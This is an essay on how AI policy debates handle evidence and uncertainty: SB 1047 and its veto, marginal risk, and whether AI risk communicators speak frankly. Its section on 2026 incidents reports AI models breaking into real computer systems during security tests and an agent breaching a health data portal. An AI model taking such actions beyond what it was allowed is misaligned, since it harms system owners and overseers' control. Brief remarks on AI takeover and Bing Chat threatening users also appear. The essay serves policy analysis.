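The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered damage on that scale by an AI system acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime.

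Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how to test it for these dangers. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. It would have been illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

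Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. She also pointed out that developers had no standard test for whether a model could cause critical harm. On 15 August, she and seven other House Democrats from California told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" (Roll Call, 2024). Google and the open-source developer Mozilla also opposed the bill.

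The absence of mass deaths caused by AI models so far is a weak reason to reject a law meant to prevent the first such case. The lack of tests is a better reason, because a company cannot reliably comply with a requirement to measure something nobody knows how to measure.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered both points. He said the risks were well documented, since OpenAI and Anthropic had each named weapons as a possible threat from their own models, and that "Terminator" scenarios were not the bill's focus. He added that the bill mainly required the largest companies to run safety tests they had already promised, and that lawmakers who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. He was right about the problem with waiting, but a test can be worth running and still be too crude to decide whether a company has broken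 the law.

Lofgren's position was also narrower than her remark about evidence suggests. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that there was no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law at this time". But they supported the bill's whistleblower protections, and welcomed its public reporting requirements because these would reveal more about the risks of advanced AI.

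### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He mainly criticised the bill for singling out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security, and that it could also impose strict standards on harmless uses of large models.

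This criticism would apply even if everyone agreed on how dangerous AI is, and part of it supports a broader law. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough. He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, noticed a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy" during the debate, many of them from people who doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe. These people used the term to mean that binding rules should wait for strong evidence of the harm they address. The name makes this view easier to defend, because hardly anyone wants to be against evidence.

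### Marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a harder line than Newsom. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado (2023) told a US Senate forum that people who predicted the end of humanity often offered "minimal or no data". A few months after the veto, in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) proposed that governments keep to their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. He wrote that many people had thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, but that companies had since run far more powerful models for years with minimal effects on security.

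Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, since a law should get credit only for the harm it prevents. SB 1047 already applied a version of this idea by not counting harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But Casado demands that we understand the marginal risk before regulating, and he does not explain how outsiders could do the thorough research he calls for when AI companies hold much of the information. The comparison with older technology also gives little guidance on loss of control, because older computer systems pose almost no such risk, so nearly all of it is marginal. The false alarm over GPT-2 shows that experts can overestimate a model's danger, but it is not evidence that later models are safe.

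Fortune (2024) reports that Casado acknowledged that a venture capitalist clearly had a bias. "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," he said, but he said he had found himself driving it in the debate over SB 1047.

### Who produces the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users, and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure. It is easy to detect whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but harder to detect subtle prejudice in its choice of words, and harder still to detect effects on a whole society.

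Evidence from experience is especially unhelpful about unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made the warnings easier to neglect. The people who do the research also tend to benefit from the technology, and many of them have taken money from the companies that sell it. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2 percent of which mentioned any possible harm, and another of several prestigious universities, where 88 percent of the AI faculty had at some time worked for large technology companies or received funding from them.

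Casper and colleagues argue persuasively that missing evidence of harm is weak evidence of safety. But they list only biases that hide danger, not those that exaggerate it. Researchers who study AI risks for a living have a reason to publish alarming results, and so do companies that want their products to look powerful.

They also compare the AI debate with earlier campaigns of manufactured doubt by printing three quotations with the subject blacked out and inviting readers to guess which one is about AI. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In the third, from their letter to Newsom, the House Democrats grant that the risks may justify the precaution and continue, "But current evidence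 suggests otherwise."

The resemblance is striking, but the exercise is unfair to Lofgren. In her letter of 7 August, almost the same words refer only to the risks of open-source models, which developers release for others to use and modify. She was relying on a federal report from the previous month, which had advised the government to monitor these models but not restrict them for now. Blacking out the subject makes her judgement about one part of the bill read like a dismissal of AI risk in general. Schneider's critics had cut his interview in a similar way. The two older quotations also come from debates in which the doubters were wrong, and people who correctly doubted a false alarm would have sounded the same.

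Casper and colleagues make the more specific charge that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, did not disclose five of the researchers' ties to companies that AI rules might affect. One of the five was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded technology firms. The group later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations. It did list such ties in the expanded version it published in 2025. Policymakers were entitled to know about them from the start, but the ties do not refute the statement, just as tobacco money did not refute Fisher's hypothesis.

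### Rules that produce evidence

The most useful part of *Pitfalls* is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they consider it a reason to pass process rules at once, because these are evidence-seeking policies that produce the missing knowledge.

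"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes fifteen goals. One is a government institute to study AI risks. Nine would require developers to document their work. Developers would register their most advanced models, describe what they are for, assess the risks, have an outsider assess them too, and explain how they plan to reduce them. They would also report on how people use the models after release, and document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. The remaining five goals are to publish these documents with sensitive parts removed, let courts compare a company's documents with its competitors', label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require reports of serious incidents. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen goals and partly met five, while the United States met only the goal of having a government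 institute.

Requiring companies to document dangers matters because they otherwise have a reason not to. Lawyers commonly advise firms to keep engineers from recording dangers in emails, since an opposing lawyer may one day read those emails to a jury. A duty to document removes the advantage of staying ignorant. If courts and the public can read the results, companies also have a reason to be careful.

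Casper and colleagues answer the objection that the rules would be a burden by noting that leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues make the good point that it would do so only by persuading policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. They are less careful about costs, calling the downside of making some companies do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating it. Fifteen sets of duties could be expensive for a smaller developer.

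SB 1047 consisted mostly of process rules. The main exception was its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the demand for better evidence is easier to understand for that ban than for the duty to report incidents. Lofgren and Eshoo made a similar distinction when they called the bill too restrictive but welcomed its reporting requirements. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, shifted toward such requirements, and Newsom signed it in 2025. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability.

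Rules meant to gather evidence can also become a way to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry's calls for more research did. A law that requires companies to report on their models is more valuable if legislators decide in advance which findings would lead to stricter rules.

### The case for restraint

Bommasani and his co-authors wrote that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", and that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risk might do more harm than good. They did not ask governments to do nothing. Their position fits the threshold rule, under which the danger must be more probable to justify a more burdensome measure. Casper and colleagues say much the same about substantive rules, but they worry mainly that opponents will use the demand for evidence to block even measures that impose little burden.

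Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton go further. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), quoted by Casper and colleagues, they call it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." They also argue against the precautionary principle. Their view has considerable force, because under the threshold rule even a made-up probability of extinction would justify almost any law, while the law's burdens are real and fall on identifiable people. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that SB 1047 would discourage companies from releasing open models and strengthen the position of the largest firms. If the scenario behind a law can never be tested, legislators may also never find out that the law was a mistake.

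The research literature gives this view some support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to back them up. Some defined dangerous AI by whether it was conscious, which nobody knows how to test. Few considered who would own the systems or what infrastructure they would need. Bareis and colleagues argue that such speculation distracts regulators from present harms. However, their review covers only peer-reviewed papers found in two academic databases in September 2024, and they acknowledge that most of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals.

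A government that rejects a safety rule as too expensive is acting as though the danger were below some threshold, even if it never estimates a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such estimates are unreliable, but that makes the case for inaction as uncertain as the case for action.

A better response to uncertainty is to look for measures that are worth having at almost any probability. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. In November 2026 they founded a research organisation with Bommasani and set out its outlook. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of human and organisational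 change to limit how fast it transforms society. They want a broad set of defences and consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, the most neglected.

Secure computers protect a hospital against an attack by an AI system or a teenager, so nobody has to settle the odds of an AI catastrophe before paying for them. Lofgren and Eshoo used similar reasoning when they recommended controlling the physical tools that people need to make weapons. This kind of resilience helps less against extinction or permanent loss of control, since a society cannot recover from either. Building resilience also takes time, and there may not be enough if AI improves faster than institutions do.

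### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads with advisers nominated by about thirty countries, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than researchers can study their effects. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. The term does not specify which mistake is worse. As with any inductive risk, that depends on the consequences of each.

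Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice in the month of the veto, and they delivered *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, and colleagues wrote that evidence includes forecasts, simulations, historical cases and tests in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as well as harm that has already happened. They drew a lesson about public transparency from the regulation of consumer products such as tobacco, and one about the value of simulations from energy policy. Exxon's accurate forecasts of warming were evidence of this kind. By this definition, Lofgren's remark that advanced models had not yet caused mass casualties covers only part of the evidence.

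The report recommended several policies that generate evidence, including protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test AI systems. According to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, the final version noted that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks had grown since the March draft, with developers themselves reporting jumps in what their models could do.

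### Testing the tobacco comparison

Two studies from 2026 offer some data on whether AI companies behave as tobacco companies did. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of 100 news stories about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers looked for signs of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies instead of the public, and identified 27 patterns and 249 cases. Attempts to control the narrative were among the most common, especially claims that regulation stifles innovation and that red tape harms the national interest.

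This is good evidence that AI companies try to influence the law, as most large industries do, but weaker evidence of manufactured doubt. "Regulation stifles innovation" is a claim about a drawback of regulation, and someone can make it while fully accepting AI's dangers. News stories also tend to cover conflict and scandal, so counting cases in them cannot show how common the behaviour is. The researchers say they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

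In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses offered less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. If companies were trying to overwhelm regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments *alone* let companies capture regulators through information.

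The result counts against one version of the tobacco comparison, in which industry submits large amounts of favorable science. It fits another version quite well, in which companies argue that the evidence is missing, because they can do that without citing any. Citation counts also don't measure how much influence a comment had, and companies can lobby officials in private. Tran and colleagues mention an earlier study in which opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not been peer reviewed. Checking the quality of AI companies' sources in a similar way would be a better test than counting them.

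### Companies that warn about their own products

A more obvious problem with the comparison is that tobacco executives said cigarettes were not known to be harmful, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said their technology might wipe out humanity. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) calls this a radically new way to avoid regulation, and notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. In his view, AI companies talk about future catastrophe to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to suggest that only they can control what they build. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but that none of them observed it.

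*At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) treats the warnings as marketing. In the 1970s the engineer Gene Amdahl accused IBM's sales staff of spreading "fear, uncertainty and doubt" about his company's computers. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI companies now spread fear about their own products to look like the only people fit to manage them. One of his examples is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available.

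Executives have an interest in looking both powerful and responsible, and listeners should take that into account. But neither critic has anything like the internal papers that exposed the tobacco companies, and Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan unlikely. Musk called AI our biggest existential threat in 2014, before ChatGPT gave companies a product to advertise or regulation to fend off, and prominent scientists such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have also signed public warnings. If the warnings were mainly a way to obtain convenient laws, the industry would probably have supported SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk that applied only to the largest models. Some executives have asked for regulation, but Google and other large companies opposed the bill.

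A simpler explanation is that a company can sincerely fear a danger and still resist a particular rule that would cost it money. Outsiders can compare the company's warnings with its response to such rules. In 2026 dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that there was only a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks carried out by AI, and asked governments to pay for defences. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* quotes J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen, who replied that if the threat is serious enough for urgent government action, it is serious enough for binding rules on the companies that created it. Branch's argument holds whether or not the companies are sincere, so it is more useful than guessing at their motives.

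The suspicion also changes the double ethical bind for people who work at AI companies. Critics accuse them of advertising when they stress the danger, but they sound like tobacco executives when they stress the doubts.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2024 Lofgren called the risks behind SB 1047 hypothetical, and Casado wrote that talk of marginal risk rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". The risk of AI cyberattacks is no longer hypothetical. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breached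 a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September.

SB 1047 would have required companies to report incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, for instance because a model did something no user had asked for or safety controls failed. Some of these cases might well have qualified. None came close to causing mass casualties, so Lofgren's sentence about the lack of such evidence is still literally true. But it now supports a much weaker conclusion, because AI systems have taken some of the steps that would lead to the kind of disaster the bill described.

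The incidents are less informative about extinction. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and ignored signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. A model that goes too far in following an instruction is a different problem from one that deliberately works against people. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, rejects the more dramatic description but accepts that the systems pose risks. An AI risk communicator can fairly cite the break-ins as proof that current safeguards fail, but not that humanity is about to lose control.

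The public learned of most of the incidents from the companies themselves, and the delay in Australia is a good argument for a legal duty to report them promptly.

### What opponents of regulation still argue

The claim that there is nothing to regulate is now much less persuasive, but other arguments from uncertainty remain. One is that governments should begin with transparency. *Transformer*'s "Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up" reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours disclosure laws that would give policymakers the evidence to write stricter rules later. He worries that detailed rules written too early would amount to "safety theater". Gathering evidence first makes sense only if there is enough time to use it, and the article objects that the plan does not fit Amodei's own forecast that extremely powerful AI is only a year or two away.

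Another surviving argument is over who bears the burden of proof. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, all of which would let the federal government block dangerous models. None had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a draft that Anthropic circulated and *Politico* published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

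Supporters of either approach can agree that AI might cause a catastrophe and that nobody knows how likely one is. That doubt can keep a model off the market if the company needs approval first, but it lets the company go ahead if the government has to prove imminent danger. Imminent danger is particularly hard to prove for a kind of disaster that has never happened, because the clearest evidence may come too late to be useful.

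## What AI risk communicators say and how they defend it

Schneider described scientists who feel pressure to leave out their doubts, and some AI risk communicators are in the same position. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent should give the public several caveats, but sounding alarmed seems necessary in a television interview. Another researcher may think catastrophe is more likely than not. His honest view is alarming, but he feels pressure to sound moderate so that officials will keep listening.

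This second form of the dilemma resembles the reverse bind that Schmidt considered in climate science, where a scientist plays down the worst case to keep people hopeful. But people who tone down their warnings about AI mostly worry that officials will think they are cranks.

Because both forms exist, a hedge is hard to interpret. The first researcher could say "AI could pose serious risks in some scenarios" and be stating their view fairly, while the second would be concealing theirs. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, how much danger would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Matheny said that he didn't know and that the question was very difficult, then listed measures he thought worthwhile in any case, such as outside audits. A critic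 who believed Matheny was privately more worried called this evasive. Someone else thought it a stretch to treat "I don't know" as a lie. The senators had no way to tell whether Matheny was unsure or was hiding a firm belief.

### Whether silence is lying

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They said that many people working to prevent AI catastrophe privately believed all progress towards AGI should already have stopped, but supported milder measures in public. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. In their view, people who hide their beliefs in ways that "predictably" mislead others are lying, whatever their intentions.

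Leahy and Alfour also thought the silence was bad strategy. When they asked politicians and investors to support a halt, they heard that most safety experts considered further development acceptable. Each moderate who kept quiet therefore made it harder for others to speak. They told people who complained about the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers respectable, that those people themselves helped set that range.

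Leahy and Alfour's definition is too broad as it stands. One reader pointed out that he leaves nearly everyone with a false belief by not mentioning that he takes iron supplements once a week. Leahy and Alfour had serious matters in mind, which excludes the supplements but doesn't settle who has to speak. On Barimah's account of trust, people who advise the public or a government about AI have a duty to speak, and an adviser who leaves out what he considers the main danger betrays those who rely on him.

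In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour answered readers who denied that omission is lying. One had argued that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, so a person can tell the truth without telling all of it. That reader may be right about what the word "lie" means, but the argument is a poor defence of omission, because courts ask for the whole truth to stop witnesses from misleading a jury with part of it.

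Other critics denied that they were hiding anything. Leahy and Alfour had singled out the AI researcher Paul Christiano for his silence. He replied that he often said it would be safer to build AI systems later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected a slowdown to require clearer evidence of risk. Another researcher wrote that many of the accused thought measures other than a pause could bring the risk below 10 percent. If so, they disagreed with Leahy and Alfour and were not concealing their beliefs.

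But some moderates do seem to have held back. A reader's comment on *AI #35: Responsible Scaling Policies* recalls hearing from people in AI governance that the "pragmatists" supported strong regulation but were "just not allowed to say it", and would speak up when the time was right. The commenter had come to doubt this. Another person, who had interviewed policy advocates while assessing a grant, found that many argued for regulation by citing the risk of biological weapons designed with AI because they considered that argument easier to defend, although they worried more about AI taking over.

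He did not call this a lie, because the advocates also believed in the danger from weapons, and people in politics rarely volunteer everything they think. He would have called it a lie if they had given a falsely low estimate when asked directly about a takeover. That seems the right line between falsehood and emphasis, but emphasis can still do harm. A government that hears only about weapons may write rules that keep dangerous people away from AI but do little about an AI system that is dangerous on its own.

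### The case for plain speech

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI for many years. He agrees that people should say what they believe, but his main argument is that doing so works. In 2025, he set out his evidence in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a few months before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

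At one private dinner, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. Their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran obtain nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might begin to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

The rest comes from requests for endorsements of the book. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. People they had only a slight connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well.

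Soares admits that this evidence is filtered. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. He also couldn't share the details of many private conversations. Seven people are too few to represent a profession, and someone can call a book important without accepting its title. The officials' responses are the most informative, because some praised the book privately, but no member of Congress who did so would endorse it publicly. This suggests that blunt warnings had become acceptable in conversation before politicians thought it safe to repeat them in public.

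### Two readings of SB 1047

Soares had urged the people drafting SB 1047 to name the threat of extinction and propose rules strong enough to prevent it. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that this advice was wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance had attacked AI regulation for helping China or protecting large companies. He inferred that politicians saw it as an attempt to control an ordinary industry. He thought they had reason to be suspicious, since people who expect AI to kill everyone would usually ask for something stronger than annual safety reports.

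Soares grants that the episode could not settle the argument, because each side could fit it to what they already believed. Newsom's veto message supports neither reading well, since he mainly objected to singling out models by their size and cost. Soares also makes the bill sound weaker than it was. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked who would have switched to supporting a stricter bill, given that AI companies and investors were lobbying against the mild one. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a bill about extinction to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. What counts as "effective" therefore depends on the goal. Someone who wants a law this year and someone who wants to shift opinion over several years can both be right even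 if they give opposite advice.

The friend later said that the book's endorsements slightly challenged their view of what people in Washington would accept, but added that courage working in 2025 didn't show it would have worked in 2023. A man who co-wrote an AI report in 2023 agreed. He recalled strong resistance to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI", and thought that pushing harder at the time would have backfired.

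### Courage in content and confidence in tone

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem, not sounding certain or being rude. A speaker can acknowledge that a senator is free to disagree, state the belief plainly and offer to go through the reasons later. Soares approves of sentences such as "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death."

He disapproves when someone who thinks the danger is substantial argues that even a very small chance deserves attention because the consequences would be so large. The reasoning is sound, since it is the threshold rule applied to extinction. But a speaker who puts the probability at 50 percent and argues this way misleads listeners about how likely he thinks extinction is. One commenter added that the argument puts people off, because strangers constantly ask them for sacrifices because of a tiny chance of something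 enormous, and they have learned to ignore such requests.

Distinguishing content from tone removes much of the apparent conflict between speaking courageously and including caveats. The sentence is alarming, but by saying "on my model" the speaker also tells the senator that the estimate is one person's judgement.

In the discussion that followed *A case for courage*, Shlegeris agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed of their views. But he thought it was a mistake to present a belief as obvious to an audience that does not find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid or is an ideologue, and they lose the chance to ask why anyone would believe it. He had made this mistake in a talk, and now tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, such as that AI will matter enormously, and which are harder, such as that AI systems might try to take resources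 from people. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

They disagreed more about how common timidity is, each generalising from the people he knew. Soares believes that safety researchers spend so long arguing over whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent that they sound hopelessly unsure when an official asks how bad things are, forgetting that they all consider the race to build superintelligence reckless. Shlegeris doubted this. He said he didn't know anyone who had lost their nerve in front of officials for this reason, and that the people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 were quite willing to call the lack of constraints on AI companies ridiculous.

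Another participant, who put the risk closer to 25 percent, could imagine many ways a movement to stop AI might make things worse, so he would not simply say that the race should stop. He compared this to the Iranian leftists who were confident that the Shah's regime had to end, and were right in a sense, but did not get what they wanted. He was hedging about the remedy, and could have done so while speaking plainly about the danger. Some researchers apparently fail to separate the two. According to one commenter, they wish AI development would stop but fear a badly designed halt, and outsiders hear them say only that stopping is naive.

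### The case for moderation

Advocates of moderation often point out that congressional staff have little time and judge a proposal partly by who brings it. If an enthusiastic amateur makes a clumsy case for licensing AI developers, staff may dismiss the idea, and an established group that proposes something similar six months later has to overcome that impression. The man who had interviewed policy advocates thought this effect was real, but he also suspected that it leads advocates to discourage one another from speaking, so that the Overton window never moves.

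The venture capitalist Albert Wenger believes that AI threatens human existence and that silence is not an option. In *Artificial Intelligence Existential Risk Dilemmas*, he writes, "We need to be measured, so that we can be steadfast." He recommends acknowledging other harms from AI, such as biased algorithms, and watching for companies that use talk of extinction to burden their competitors with regulation. But he is glad that people such as Yudkowsky take an uncompromising position, because this makes it easier for others to raise the subject.

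That division of labour is honest if the uncompromising people are more worried than the moderate ones, but dishonest if they all hold the same view and some pretend to be more moderate.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, gives similar advice to ordinary people. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting from shared values, avoiding jargon and hyperbole, and pointing to real incidents before discussing future systems. It also warns that people who hear no source of hope will feel hopeless. Most of this advice is good manners, but a speaker can honestly offer hope only if they have some. Under Soares's rule, someone who expects catastrophe would have to say so.

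### One sentence without a probability

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that avoids both forms of the dilemma. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

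The sentence has no caveats and hardly needs any, because it makes no claim about how likely extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance at 2 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent could both sign it without exaggerating or holding back. It was also short enough for newsreaders to read out in full.

This leaves readers to guess what the signatories think. The comparison with nuclear war could mean that disaster is close, or that AI is one of many remote dangers. The statement also doesn't say what anyone should do, which is partly why people who were building AI could sign it alongside people who wanted them to stop. It showed that concern about extinction was respectable, but governments needed other sources to judge how large the danger was.

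### Ignorance as the warning

Another approach is to make the lack of knowledge the main point, as the physicist in Desmond's radiation leak example could do. The Center for AI Safety's guide tells people not to pretend to have all the answers, since "the uncertainty is part of the problem." Soares often falls back on a similar claim, that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

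A researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent can both honestly warn that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people. Outsiders can also check this claim better than a probability, by asking AI companies for their plan for controlling one.

The argument that no one knows how to control superintelligence depends on a second claim, that someone may soon build it. A listener who thinks superintelligence is a century away can agree that no one knows how to control it and still not be frightened. This ignorance also doesn't by itself make extinction more probable. The honest form of the argument puts the burden of proof on builders, who should be able to show that something is safe before they risk other people's lives on it.

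### The fear of crying wolf

Wenger worries first that if campaigners push hard now and nothing terrible happens, people will dismiss the danger for years. He thinks this has happened to climate campaigners since the 1980s. The oceans absorbed most of the extra heat, so daily life seemed to go on as before and later warnings were easier to ignore. At a conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said people had already begun to discount warnings about AI because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world.

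A writer who fears an AI catastrophe asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI disaster that had proved wrong, and received none that met her standard. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, which people often cite as a false alarm, reflected the company's worries about misuse such as disinformation. Others accuse Hinton of raising a false alarm, but he predicted in 2023 that AI would become smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can declare him wrong until 2043. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the writer's request, and many of them agreed with her, so she could easily have missed something.

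She did find proposals for strict rules on models that turned out to be fairly harmless. In 2023, the non-profit The Future Society classed models as potentially catastrophic if their training used 10^23 or more computing operations, a level that publicly available models had already passed. She did not count this as a false prediction, because asking for a precaution is different from forecasting a disaster. That is correct, but the public may not notice the difference unless campaigners point it out. She therefore urged campaigners to stress their uncertainty about dates, and accepted that if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appeared within ten years, it would be fair to say they had cried wolf.

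A reader objected that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. He put the chance of doom at about 90 percent and was willing to lose his reputation if humanity survived. If he is right, nobody will be left to give him credit, so only people who see his forecast fail can judge it.

The probability a speaker gives also affects how much trust they lose if no catastrophe happens. Suppose one person gives a 90 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade and another gives 10 percent. A decade without one is nine times as likely on the second person's view as on the first's, so it should badly damage trust in the first person and hardly affect trust in the second. Hedging therefore protects a speaker's future credibility, if people remember the hedge.

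*Notes from the other existential risk* (August 2026), an essay by someone who has spent most of their career persuading people to care about climate change, describes how a movement can lose this protection. The 1.5-degree warming target gave campaigners something to hold governments to. But many people came to see it as a cliff edge, while the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 degrees, campaigners had to explain that the cause was not lost. The essay suggests that predicted dates for AGI could create the same problem, and recommends preparations that make sense whichever forecast is right.

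The same essay reports that constant messages of doom produced denial and helplessness, and that people responded better to messages about effects on their own lives. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people worried about job losses and only 27 percent about AI escaping human control. The survey does not show that talking about jobs would win support for measures against extinction. A speaker who believes extinction is the main danger but discusses only jobs is doing what Soares calls cowardice. The essay also notes that AI campaigners have a harder task than climate campaigners did, because people hope AI will cure diseases such as cancer, which nobody expected of fossil fuels, and because AI campaigners cannot cite a scientific consensus as climate scientists could.

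### How people received Jacob Coxon's warning

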